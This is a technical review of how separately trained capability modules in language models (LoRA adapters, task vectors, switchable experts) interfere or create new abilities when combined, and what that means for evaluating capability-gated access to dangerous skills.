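# Interference and new capabilities when AI capability modules are combined

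## Modules, configurations and the argument from separate tests

A capability module is a set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that gives a language model one skill, such as writing code or answering questions about viruses. Developers can train or remove each module separately from the rest of the model. One model can hold many modules, and developers can switch on different sets of them for different tasks or users. The number of possible sets grows so fast as modules are added that nobody can test them all, so evaluators want to test each module by itself and infer how any set will behave. This inference can fail if modules interfere, so that a skill gets worse when another module is active, or if modules together produce an ability that none of them shows alone.

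### Base model, adapter and task vector

Developers add modules to a base model, a shared model that has been pretrained, meaning trained on a very large body of general text. To teach the base model a particular task, developers usually fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller set of examples of that task, which changes its weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *LoRA* that these changes take as many numbers to store as the model itself. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, every new task meant storing another 175 billion numbers.

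Their solution was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a d × k weight matrix W in the base model, LoRA freezes W and trains two smaller matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the adapted layer can use W + BA in place of W, turning an input x into Wx + BAx. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3's layers, has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have 98,304 at r = 4. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 this way and cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One copy of the base model and a hundred of these files take up about 354 gigabytes, whereas a hundred full copies would take up 35 terabytes.

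*LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines, writes the adapted weights as W + γBA, where the constant γ multiplies the update BA. Changing γ can adjust the strength of the update, and setting it to 0 gives the unchanged base model. Thinking Machines found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets, but fall behind once the data exceed the capacity of the thin matrices B and A.

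*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) creates a module by fine-tuning a whole model and then subtracting the base model's weights. The difference, τ, is called the task vector. It can be added to the base weights θ as θ + λτ, and λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model. A smaller positive λ applies the task at partial strength, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the task. A LoRA adapter is in effect a compact task vector, because its BA is exactly the difference between the adapted matrix and the original.

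### Ways of combining modules

The simplest method, merging, adds the weight updates of several modules to the base model's weights, θ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …). The result is a single set of weights that takes no more compute to run than the base model.

All the modules should come from the same base model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Reordering the hidden units in a network layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as their connections are reordered to match. Two networks that start from different random weights therefore keep their features in unrelated places, and averaging the networks mixes weights that do not correspond. Fine-tuning from a shared base leaves the units in place. Besides adding the modules' weight updates together, some merging methods prune them or reconcile their signs to reduce conflict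 between modules.

When two LoRA adapters modify the same matrix, their contributions to its output add exactly, because (W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x equals Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x. This is guaranteed only for that matrix's output. The sum then passes through non-linear functions into the next layer, where each module's update acts on an input that the other module has already altered. Such inputs may not have occurred in either module's training. Adding the weights is therefore always possible, but it does not by itself ensure that the modules' effects on behaviour add.

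Developers can also keep modules as separate blocks, run them side by side and sum their outputs. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built such a design, which they call GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core block and several small auxiliary blocks, one for each sensitive subject. All of them read the same input h, and the layer passes on

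m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h),

where each E is a block and each m is a switch with the value 1 or 0. The core's switch, m₁, always stays at 1. Setting another switch to 0 deletes that block's term from the sum.

Other designs put a router in front of the blocks, which are then called experts. A router is a small trained component that decides which experts process each word or word fragment and how much weight each output gets. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each owner of a private data set trained an expert next to a frozen copy of a public one. Anyone running the model can later add or drop an expert by adding or dropping its row in the router. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety in separate runs, averaged the parts of the model that the experts share, and then trained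 only the router. The comparison with switches fits these designs less well, because the router divides the work on each word among the available experts, and removing one changes how much the others do.

Another approach starts from one complete model and withdraws parts of it. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) rewrote weight matrices of a pretrained model as products BA. The notation is the same as in LoRA, but here the product replaces the original matrix W instead of being added to it. Keeping only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A gives a matrix that can carry out fewer computations, and adding the rest back restores the full model. A model trained only at full rank can become fragile when its rank is reduced, so they trained the model at both full rank and a randomly chosen lower rank at every step. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas,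 Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) gave each matrix its own setting, so that each user can have a different pattern of restrictions. *EMO* (2026) describes a model with many small experts, from which a user picks the subset that suits one domain.

### Why developers want this

One motive for merging is that it can reuse existing task vectors without the original data or further training. Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for task vectors compatible with a single text model and found 427 candidates.

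Modular models also take fewer resources to maintain. If a developer adds one subject at a time and retrains on everything at each step, the first round covers one subject, the second two and the third three, so the total work grows with the square of the number of subjects. Morrison and colleagues train only the new expert and the router, so their total work grows in proportion to the number of subjects. *EMO* saves memory, because an application that only writes code need not load the experts for biomedicine.

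The other motive is to give different users different capabilities. The knowledge that helps one person make a vaccine overlaps with what another would need to make a weapon. A developer could filter the dangerous material out of the training data, but Anthropic said when presenting the GRAM research that this yields one model with a fixed set of capabilities. Giving advanced virology to a vetted biosecurity laboratory but not to the public would then take two training runs, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. With removable modules, one run would produce both versions. Shi and colleagues add cases unrelated to weapons. A coding assistant might use a company's internal repositories only for engineers with access to them, and a licence might forbid commercial use of the data behind one expert.

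Commercial providers already give different users different access, though by other means. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic described the GRAM results as preliminary and had not applied the method to any of its production models.

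### Counting configurations

A configuration is a choice of which modules are active and at what strength. Roland and colleagues call this a capability profile. If each module is either on or off, n modules give 2ⁿ configurations.

One of the GRAM models has four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. These allow 2⁴ = 16 configurations: the core alone, four with a single module, six with two, four with three and one with all four. An evaluator who tests the core alone and then with each module separately has covered five of the 16.

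| On/off modules | Configurations | Covered by separate tests | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 247 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 1,048,555 |

Testing every combination of eight modules is still manageable if each test is quick, and Ilharco and colleagues did try every subset of eight task vectors for image classifiers. Roland and colleagues also trained small models on children's stories with up to twenty removable topics. Testing all of the roughly one million configurations of a twenty-topic model would take about 120 years at an hour each.

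There are even more configurations if modules can be set to intermediate strengths, since n modules with ten settings each give 10ⁿ. Vanagas and colleagues had 84 adjustable matrices with ten levels each, which gives 10⁸⁴ configurations, so they could measure only a shortlist.

### The argument from separate tests

Anyone who wants to approve a configuration without testing it has to reason from the tests that do exist. The reasoning runs as follows.

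1. Evaluators have tested each module alone.
2. The effects of the modules add up on the inputs that matter.
3. No capability appears in combination that is absent from the parts.
4. Therefore evaluators can judge untested configurations from the separate tests.

Premise 1 can mostly be established with n + 1 rounds of testing, but it can still be false in ways that are easy to miss. An evaluator may test a coding module for coding and never check how it affects the model's refusal of dangerous requests. The evaluator may also test a module at a different strength from the one used in the merge. Ilharco and colleagues choose the strength, λ, on held-out data to suit the merged model, so a task vector tested at full strength may be merged at a fraction of it. And if a test fails to draw out what a module can do, the rest of the argument relies on an underestimate of the module's capability.

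Premise 2 needs a stated measure. Effects are additive on that measure when the joint effect of the modules equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the base model answers 30% of a set of chemistry questions, one module raises this to 40% and another raises it to 45%. If the effects are additive, the model will answer 55% with both modules active. If it scores clearly above or below 55%, the premise is false for that pair and those questions.

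Whether two modules count as additive can depend on the measure alone. If each module raises a percentage score from 30 to 80, the two cannot be additive on that score, whatever happens inside the model, because the sum would be 130 and the score stops at 100. The choice of inputs matters at least as much. Modules for virology and programming might be additive on questions about either subject but not on requests that need both, and evaluators have most reason to worry about requests of that kind. Testing pairs of modules is also not enough, because three modules can be additive in every pair and still interact when all three are on.

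If premise 2 held for every conceivable task, premise 3 would follow, because modules that each have no effect alone would also have no effect together. But evaluators test a finite list of tasks, and effects that add up on those tasks may not add up on others. Premise 3 would be false if the base model failed a task both on its own and with any single module active, but solved it with two. It would also be false if a behaviour that nobody trained for appeared only after a merge.

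Two modules can each fail a test alone but pass it together, even when their effects on the underlying score add exactly. If the base model scores 30, each module adds 12, and the pass mark is 50, the model fails with 42 when it has either module and passes with 54 when it has both.

How much a false premise damages the conclusion depends on what the evaluator needs from it. A customer who wanted two skills will be disappointed if one module interferes with the other, but interference is more serious if it weakens the module that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Someone deciding on access may need only an assurance that no configuration exceeds some level of dangerous skill. For that, it is enough that no combination outperforms the sum of its parts on the relevant measure, and strict additivity is not needed. Premises that hold up to a known error would still support an estimate,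 though the error may grow with every module switched on. Evaluators who believe that modules interact only in pairs could test every pair in addition to the separate modules. With twenty modules, they would have 190 pairs to test instead of about a million configurations.

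## When the effects of two modules add up

To find out whether the effects of two modules add, an evaluator needs four scores from the same test: one with neither module active, one with module A alone, one with module B alone and one with both. If f stands for the score, the interaction of A and B is

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

For the chemistry modules described earlier, a joint score of 55% gives an interaction of 55 − 40 − 45 + 30 = 0. A joint score of 62% would give +7 points, and 50% would give −5.

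Regrouping the same four terms gives [f(A and B) − f(B)] − [f(A) − f(neither)], which is the change A makes when B is already on, minus the change A makes by itself. If the interaction is zero, these two changes are equal, so testing A alone also measures A's effect when B is on, as premise 2 of the argument from separate tests requires.

Modules can have a negative interaction without interfering with each other. At 50%, the combined effect of the chemistry modules is less than the sum of their separate effects, but the model still scores higher with both than with either alone. Adding a module can also lower a score without any interaction. Suppose a model scores 50 on programming, a coding module raises this to 70, and a safety module on its own lowers it to 45. If the model scores 65 with both, it programs worse than with the coding module alone, but the interaction is 65 − 70 − 45 +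 50 = 0. Testing the safety module alone on programming would have predicted the 5-point loss exactly.

### Adding in the weights and adding in behaviour

Merging adds the weight updates exactly, but this does not make the modules' effects on behaviour add.

In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026), a task vector for number theory improved a model's accuracy on number theory problems by a wide margin, with a z-score of +3.41. Adding a second vector, for counting and probability, at half strength cut the z-score to +2.65. At full strength it fell to −0.74, so the gain was gone. With both vectors at full strength, accuracy on algebra also dropped from 61.3% to about 50%. How much of the number theory loss comes from interaction depends on the model's number theory score with the counting vector alone. If that vector damages number theory by itself, part of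 the loss is additive.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined an ideal case in which merging works perfectly. They call a model weight disentangled if each task vector changes the output only on inputs that belong to its own task. Let D₁ be the inputs of task 1 and D₂ those of task 2, with no input in both. For every x in D₁, the model's output must satisfy

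output(x; θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = output(x; θ + λ₁τ₁),

as though τ₂ were absent. The same holds for D₂ with the roles exchanged, and on all other inputs the output must match that of the base model.

This condition is stronger than additivity on any one test. On an input from D₁, the model with both vectors gives the same output as the model with τ₁ alone, and the model with τ₂ alone gives the same output as the base model. The four terms of the interaction therefore cancel in pairs, whatever score an evaluator computes from the outputs. The condition does not require the model to be linear. Doubling λ₁ may change the outputs for inputs in D₁ in any way, as long as it leaves the outputs for other inputs unchanged. The condition also does not require the modules to perform well on their tasks.

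The definition requires that D₁ and D₂ do not overlap, which is a drawback for evaluators. A request for a program that analyses viral genomes belongs to both programming and virology, so the definition does not cover it.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined a disentanglement error to measure how much two task vectors interfere in a real model. For each task, they took the share of its inputs on which adding the other task's vector changes the predicted label, then summed the two shares. In CLIP models, which match images with text, the error was small at low strengths and grew once both strengths exceeded 1. This fits the common practice of merging at strengths below 1.

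When eight task vectors were merged at the best common strength, the smallest CLIP model tested kept on average 76.5% of the accuracy that each vector gave alone, and the largest kept 88.8%. When training started from random weights instead, the smallest model reached 48.5% on single tasks but only 5.5% after merging, about the level of guessing. The disentanglement in these models therefore comes from pretraining. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) objects that the concept of disentanglement describes the desired outcome without its cause, and proves a sufficient condition for that outcome. The causes lie in how the updates share the weights.

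One possible explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network responds to the change almost linearly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing each model with its straight-line approximation around the base weights, in which the modules' effects on the output scores add exactly by construction. The approximated models did much worse on single tasks, so fine-tuning had used the non-linear part of the network's response. Even though their effects added exactly, these models kept only 82% to 90% of their single-task accuracy when merged. One task's vector could still shift the scores on another task's images in a harmful direction, and enough of these shifts changed the predicted label.

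### Additive on one measure, not on another

A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). In the simplest setting, it then picks the token with the highest logit. For a question with a one-token answer, the margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The model answers correctly when the margin is above zero.

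If the base model answers a question with a margin of +3 and two modules each lower that margin by 2, the answer is still right with only one module on (+1) but wrong with both on (−1). If the base model's margin is −3 and each module raises it by 2, the model gives the right answer only when both modules are on.

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, margin | +3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
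| Question 1, correct answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Question 2, margin | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Question 2, correct answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The margins are exactly additive on both questions, but an evaluator who counts correct answers finds interference on question 1 and, on question 2, a capability that neither module shows alone. Vanagas and colleagues proved that combining restrictions that are harmless one at a time can in this way lose every answer they were supposed to keep.

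An evaluator who recorded margins would have been warned, because the margin on question 1 fell by two thirds in each separate test. Recording margins helps in this way only where margins add. Even if all the logits add exactly, the margins may not, because the strongest wrong answer can change from one configuration to another.

Averaging over many questions smooths the jump from wrong to right into an S-shaped curve, but effects that add on the underlying scale can still look as if they don't add in the average score. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), a paper on human judgement, works out the mathematics for ratings from 0 to 100. It considers two influences that push in the same direction and add on an underlying scale, which a logistic curve converts into a rating. When all four ratings (with neither influence, each one alone, and both) are on the same side of 50, they look superadditive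 below 50 and subadditive above it.

Test scores that follow such a curve behave in the same way. Suppose each of two modules adds 1 on the underlying scale. If the base model is at −3, it scores 4.7%, each module alone raises the score to 11.9%, and both together raise it to 26.9%. Adding the two modules' percentage-point gains would predict 19.1%. If the base model is at +1, the scores are 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%, and the prediction is 103.1%. The interaction is +7.8 points near the bottom of the scale and −7.8 near the top, although each module adds 1 on the underlying scale in both cases.

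Tests of dangerous capabilities are often so hard that the base model scores near the bottom. Evaluators should therefore expect two modules together to raise the percentage score by somewhat more than the sum of their separate gains, even if their underlying effects only add. This is weak evidence that the modules have combined in some new way. It can still matter for decisions about access, because a model that solves 27% of the tasks is more dangerous than one that solves 19%, whatever the mechanism.

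Some interactions remain on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Suppose the chemistry model scores 30% with neither module, 40% with A, 45% with B and 42% with both. A raises the score when it is alone but lowers it when B is on. No such scale can make these effects additive, because A would then have to change the score in the same direction in both cases. This reversal is much better evidence of a real conflict between modules than a combined gain that differs by a few points from the sum of the separate gains.

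### Measuring interaction in a language model's output

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured additivity on the logits of language models. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and repeated a smaller set of tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They also fine-tuned all the weights of the 0.5-billion model for three tasks, to check that the results did not come from LoRA itself.

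The first four tasks were mathematics, code, following general instructions, and safety, where the training data consisted of safe responses to sensitive requests. The researchers trained each rank-16 adapter three times on 3,000 examples, using a different random seed each time. They rescaled all the task vectors to the same length, because a short vector might look additive only because it stays close to the base model.

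For each pair of modules they varied both strengths from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. This makes a 7 × 7 grid of 49 models. On two edges of the grid only one module is active, and the remaining 36 points have both. At each of those points the researchers compared the model's actual prediction for the next token with the prediction it would have made if the modules' effects had added. If ℓ(α, β) is the list of logits with module A at strength α and module B at strength β, the additive prediction is

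ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0).

This means the modules' effects on the odds multiply. If module A doubles the odds of one token against another and module B triples them, the additive prediction is that together they multiply the odds by six. The prediction uses each module's effect measured at the same strength as in the combination, so if a module's effect grows disproportionately when it is turned up, that growth does not count as an interaction with its partner.

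The researchers measured the gap between the actual and the predicted probabilities by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where KL(p ‖ m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/m) over tokens drawn from p. The result is 0 when p and q are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they share no tokens.

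A gap of a given size means more if the modules have barely changed the model than if they have changed it a great deal. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided the average gap by the average distance between the combined model and the base model, also measured as a JSD:

R = average JSD(actual, additive prediction) / average JSD(actual, base).

Both averages run over the 36 grid points and 60 prompts of one kind. The reported figure is the mean of three ratios, one per seed. An R of 8% means the departure from additivity is 8% as large as the whole change from the base model. R has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the combination is better or worse than the sum.

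### The same pair on different prompts

The main comparison was between code+safety and code+maths. Both pairs contain the same code module, so a difference between them must come from the partner. These are the results for the model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Prompts | R, code+maths | R, code+safety | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | +6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) |
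| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | +7.6 (5.6 to 9.7) |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | +2.0 (0.0 to 4.1) |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 0.9) |

Code+safety interacts 6 points more than code+maths on code prompts, but the two pairs interact equally on mathematics prompts. An evaluator who tested only mathematics prompts would conclude that additivity doesn't depend on which module is combined with the code module.

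The difference on code prompts also appeared in the other models, at 6.2 points in Qwen with 0.5 billion weights, 9.5 in Qwen with 7 billion and 4.9 in Llama. Fine-tuning all the weights gave a difference of 4.4 points. The larger Qwen model had the larger difference, which is evidence against the idea that modules interact mainly because a small network has no room for both. The larger model even showed a 2-point difference on mathematics prompts.

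On mathematics prompts, the ratios for the two pairs match, but the additive prediction still has a larger error for code+safety. Its average gap from the prediction was 0.0055, about 2.4 times the 0.0023 for code+maths. The ratios match because code+safety also moved the model 2.3 times as far from the base. On code prompts, the gap for code+safety was 4.7 times as large but the movement was only 1.4 times as large, so the ratios differ.

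To give R a scale, the researchers paired the code module with a random weight change of the same length. R averaged about 0.4%, so the effects of two unrelated directions in the weights add up almost exactly. They then paired two code modules trained from different seeds. R was 9.3% on code prompts, higher than for code+safety, although they had expected a value near the bottom of the scale.

A likely reason is that the additive prediction doubles the change made by one copy, but the network's response does not double when the push does. The researchers note that this figure reflects both the similarity of the tasks and the curvature of the network, so it is only a rough upper reference point. On code prompts, the values rise from 0.4% for an unrelated direction to 2.5% for maths, 8.5% for safety and 9.3% for a second copy of the same skill. This order suggests that modules interact more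 when they act on the same aspects of the output, but two real partners and two artificial ones are too few to establish a rule.

### Predictions made before training

If interaction between modules follows a pattern, measuring it in some pairs should help predict it in others. Zhu and colleagues tested this with two new tasks, summarising news articles and translating from English to French. Before training the new modules, they predicted in writing how each would behave with the old ones. They put pairs with the safety or instruction module in a high group, pairs with code in a middle group and pairs with mathematics in a low group.

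Each of the four high pairs was compared with each of the two low pairs, giving eight comparisons. The high pair had the larger R, averaged over six kinds of prompt, in all eight. The researchers had set 75% as the threshold for success. In the closest comparison, the high pair safety+summarisation had an R of 9.4% and the low pair maths+summarisation had 8.5%. The highest R was 16.6%, for safety+translation.

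The eight correct predictions are weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be, because the comparisons share modules. To see how easily chance could produce the result, the researchers considered all twelve ways of assigning the four old tasks to the groups. Only their own assignment predicted all eight comparisons correctly, which gives a p-value of 1/12, or 0.083, the smallest the design allows. They kept a dated record of the predictions but did not file it with an outside registry.

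The finer predictions were less accurate. High pairs beat middle pairs in five of eight comparisons. Averaging over prompts also hides large differences between prompt types. All eight high–low predictions held on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but six held on translation, four on code and three on mathematics. The safety+translation pair had an R of 38.7% on summarisation prompts and 3.8% on mathematics prompts.

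An evaluator could use such groups to decide which pairs to test first. The groups don't provide an estimate that could replace a missing test, and on code and mathematics prompts they did no better than chance. Simple comparisons of the weights also did not predict how the new pairs interacted. Other researchers have tried many more measures for this.

### The effect of the prompt template

Developers often wrap each training example in a template, a fixed introduction with headings for the instruction and the response. Zhu and colleagues trained all their modules with the template of Alpaca, an instruction data set. They tested the merged models on 60 programming problems from public benchmarks, presented in three forms.

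| Form of the same 60 prompts | Code+safety minus code+maths, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Without a template | +6.9 (3.7 to 10.9) |
| In the Alpaca template used in training | +0.3 (−0.2 to 0.9) |
| In ChatML, not used in training | +12.5 (7.7 to 20.9) |

ChatML, the chat format native to Qwen models, marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The researchers had predicted that ChatML would also make the difference disappear, but it did the opposite. They concluded that a template hides interference when the modules were trained on that template, so a merged model can pass a test in its training format and still have interference on other inputs.

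*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a companion study by the first author, changes how to read this result. Otherwise it would be a problem for evaluators, who commonly test models in such a format. The study measures the numerator and denominator of R separately. The Alpaca template increased the denominator, the distance from the base model, about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32. The numerator, the gap from the additive prediction, stayed about the same or grew to as much as two and a half times its earlier size, depending on the seed and the pair.

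Suppose the gap is 0.002 both with and without the template. R is then 0.002/0.025, or 8%, without the template and 0.002/0.32, or 0.6%, with it. The modules interact equally in both cases, but the combined model differs far more from the base model with the template, because every module has learned from thousands of examples to respond to it in a particular way. When the ratios for both pairs are close to zero, the difference between the ratios is too.

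Zhu checked this with two other wordings of the instruction template. They increased the denominator by a factor of 11 to 35, and R fell in all 18 cases across the three templates. Placing ordinary text of the same length before the prompt increased the numerator and denominator together, with no consistent change in R, and ChatML had a similar effect.

In the training format, the separate tests account for a larger share of the total change, but the error in the additive prediction is no smaller, so an evaluator should not conclude that the modules are more nearly additive in that format. Evaluators should report the ratio's numerator and denominator separately. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing merged models on unwrapped prompts like those users will send, which is sensible if requests will reach the model unwrapped. If a product puts every request into the training template, tests in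 the template match actual use better, but the evaluator should look at the size of the error as well as the ratio.

The low ratio in the template also depends on using only two modules. Zhu measured an R of 0.3% with two modules at full strength, 20% with four and 82% with six. At 82%, the departure from additivity was almost as large as the whole change from the base model. A good result for one pair in the training format is therefore no evidence that the effects of a larger set will add up.

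Interactions between pairs of modules could account for most of the rise, even if larger groups do not interact in ways that pairs don't. Six modules form 15 pairs, and for small gaps the JSD grows roughly with the square of the gap in the logits. If all 15 pairs pushed the logits in the same direction by the same amount, the JSD would be 15², or 225, times that of one pair. The observed ratio rose about 250 times. If pairs do explain most of the rise, testing every pair would be informative. Measuring R for the whole set cannot show whether the rise comes mostly from pairs or from interactions among three or more modules.

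### From token probabilities to working answers

R describes only the first token of the model's reply. For a mathematics problem, that token may be an uninformative word such as "To" or "The", whichever modules are active. Zhu and colleagues therefore also fed the models reference answers and measured the interaction at each token. The difference between the pairs was 3.7 points on code and 1.9 points (interval 0.9 to 2.9) on mathematics. The earlier measurement thus showed no difference on mathematics prompts partly because it covered only the first token.

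They also measured whether the models could write working programs, using pass@1, the share of problems on which the model's single attempt passes all the tests. They calculated the interaction from the four scores with the formula at the start of this discussion. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, the size of the interaction was 4.1 points greater for code+safety than for code+maths, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.6. On the 378 problems of MBPP+, the difference was −0.1, with an interval from −2.7 to 2.4. Both results are compatible with no difference, but the HumanEval+ result is also compatible with a large one.

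The experiments also used only three seeds, so a sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.125 even if all three point the same way. The intervals above capture variation across prompts much better than variation across training runs. The method is also limited to plain addition of task vectors. When the researchers merged the same vectors with TIES, which trims small weight changes and reconciles conflicting signs, the combined update shrank to between 40% and 70% of the plain sum, and the additive prediction overshot everywhere.

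The study's largest omission for safety decisions is that nobody tested whether the safety module still made the model refuse harmful requests. The experiments show that adding it to a code module changes next-token probabilities in a way that testing each module separately would not predict, but they don't show whether the merged model refuses too little, too much or about as often as before.

Zhu then tested whether interaction explains why merged models fail. The merged models in this test each had six modules at 1.5 times full strength. They scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 on code questions in the three seeds, while the code module alone scored about 0.9. To try to repair them, Zhu ran the base model and the six single-module models alongside each merged model as it wrote its answer. From these runs, Zhu calculated what the merged model's internal state would have been at each token if the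 modules' effects had added up, and replaced the actual state in the late layers with the calculated one.

Even with the additive state at those layers, the model still failed, scoring between 0.25 and 0.39. In two of the three seeds it did worse than before the repair. Moving the state only a quarter of the way towards the additive one raised the score in all three seeds, by between 0.01 and 0.24, so the interaction may contribute to the failure. Zhu has no explanation for this improvement. But most of the damage came from the sum of the modules' separate effects.

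This resembles the question with a margin of +3, but with six modules instead of two. Each module shifts the network's internal state by an amount the network can tolerate, but the combined shift is too large. So even if the modules' internal effects were proven to add, an evaluator could not approve the combination just because each module passed its own test. The evaluator would also need to know how close each module came to failing, and whether the modules reduce the same margin.

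## How modules interfere inside the weights

The smallest module is a rank-one update, uvᵀ, the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. For an input x, it adds u(v·x) to the layer's output. The dot product v·x measures how far x points in the direction v, so v determines which inputs trigger the update and u determines what it adds. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 is a sum of 16 such updates in each matrix it modifies, but two updates are enough to show how one module can interfere with another.

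### Two updates in one matrix

Suppose module 1 adds u₁v₁ᵀ to a matrix W, and module 2 adds u₂v₂ᵀ to the same matrix. For an input x from task 1, the merged layer's output is

Wx + u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x).

Task 1 needs only the first two terms, and the third interferes with it. The third term is zero when v₂·x = 0, meaning that x has no component in the direction of v₂. Because this depends on x, the same module can interfere on one prompt and not on another.

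Let v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (−1, 0). For x = (2, 0), module 1 adds (2, 0) and module 2 adds nothing. For x = (2, 1), module 1 still adds (2, 0), but module 2 adds (−1, 0), which cancels half of it.

The two updates in this example are orthogonal, a property that many merging methods try to produce. Two matrices are orthogonal when the products of their matching entries sum to zero. For rank-one updates that sum equals (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂), which here is −1 × 0 = 0. Orthogonality is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent interference, because the disturbance depends on how module 2 responds to task 1's inputs. If v₁ were (1, 1), for example, the updates would not be orthogonal, but module 2 would still add nothing for x = (2, 0).

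Within one matrix, the disturbance is additive, not an interaction, so an evaluator can measure it by testing module 2 alone on task 1.

In *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) write the same term for full adapters as B₂A₂h, where h is a layer's input on task 1. To remove it completely, A₂h would have to be zero for every such h. In the language model RoBERTa-large, they found that the inputs from a single task vary in so many directions that this is generally impossible. They instead start training A₂ from the directions in which the other tasks' inputs vary least. With eight merged tasks, this raised the average score from 70.0 to 76.6, while separate adapters averaged 88. The developer needs sample inputs from the other tasks before training, so the method cannot help with already published adapters.

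The evidence for making the updates themselves orthogonal is mixed. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merged accuracy rose as existing adapters were brought closer to orthogonality without using task data. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested strict orthogonality by merging all 435 pairs of 30 adapters, each of which added one concept to an image generator. In the orthogonal version, a random mask gave each output coordinate to only one of the two adapters. A control version dropped half of each adapter's coordinates independently, so the two could still overlap. Human raters judging which images better showed both concepts preferred the orthogonal version to the control in only 52.7% of cases, and preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3%.

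### Interactions that remain when updates are orthogonal

ReLU, the simplest of the non-linear functions that follow a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a layer has two units, and that module 1 adds (1, 1) to their values while module 2 adds (1, −1). These additions are orthogonal.

| Active modules | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |
| Module 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
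| Module 2 | (−0.5, −2.5) | (0, 0) |
| Both | (0.5, −1.5) | (0.5, 0) |

Neither module changes the layer's final output on its own, but together they switch on the first unit, so tests of each module alone would show no effect on this input.

Modules can also interact without any non-linear function. Suppose module 1 changes one matrix, W, by Δ₁, and module 2 changes the matrix of the next layer, W′, by Δ₂. Ignoring everything between the layers, the output is

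(W′ + Δ₂)(W + Δ₁)x = W′Wx + W′Δ₁x + Δ₂Wx + Δ₂Δ₁x.

The second term is module 1's separate effect and the third is module 2's. The last term exists only when both modules are active, even though they never modify the same matrix. With rank-one updates it equals u₂(v₂·u₁)(v₁·x), so it is zero for every input only if module 2's input direction is orthogonal to module 1's output direction. Comparing the two modules' updates to the same matrix, layer by layer, does not show whether these directions are orthogonal.

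Modules also interact through attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on the others. Attention multiplies the outputs of two matrices, so a module that changes one matrix interacts with a module that changes the other.

When the modules are weakened, these products shrink faster than each module's separate term. At half strength, each separate term falls to half its size, but Δ₂Δ₁x falls to a quarter. Three modules in three successive layers also create a product of all three updates, which falls to an eighth at half strength and is absent when only two of the modules are active.

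### Averaging factors instead of products

Developers can create further interactions by merging LoRA adapters carelessly. The average of two adapters' updates is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiplying the results gives something else:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Each adapter now contributes a quarter of its update instead of half, and two cross terms appear that belong to neither adapter. For rank-one updates, these are u₁v₂ᵀ and u₂v₁ᵀ. The first adds adapter 1's output in response to adapter 2's inputs, and the second does the reverse.

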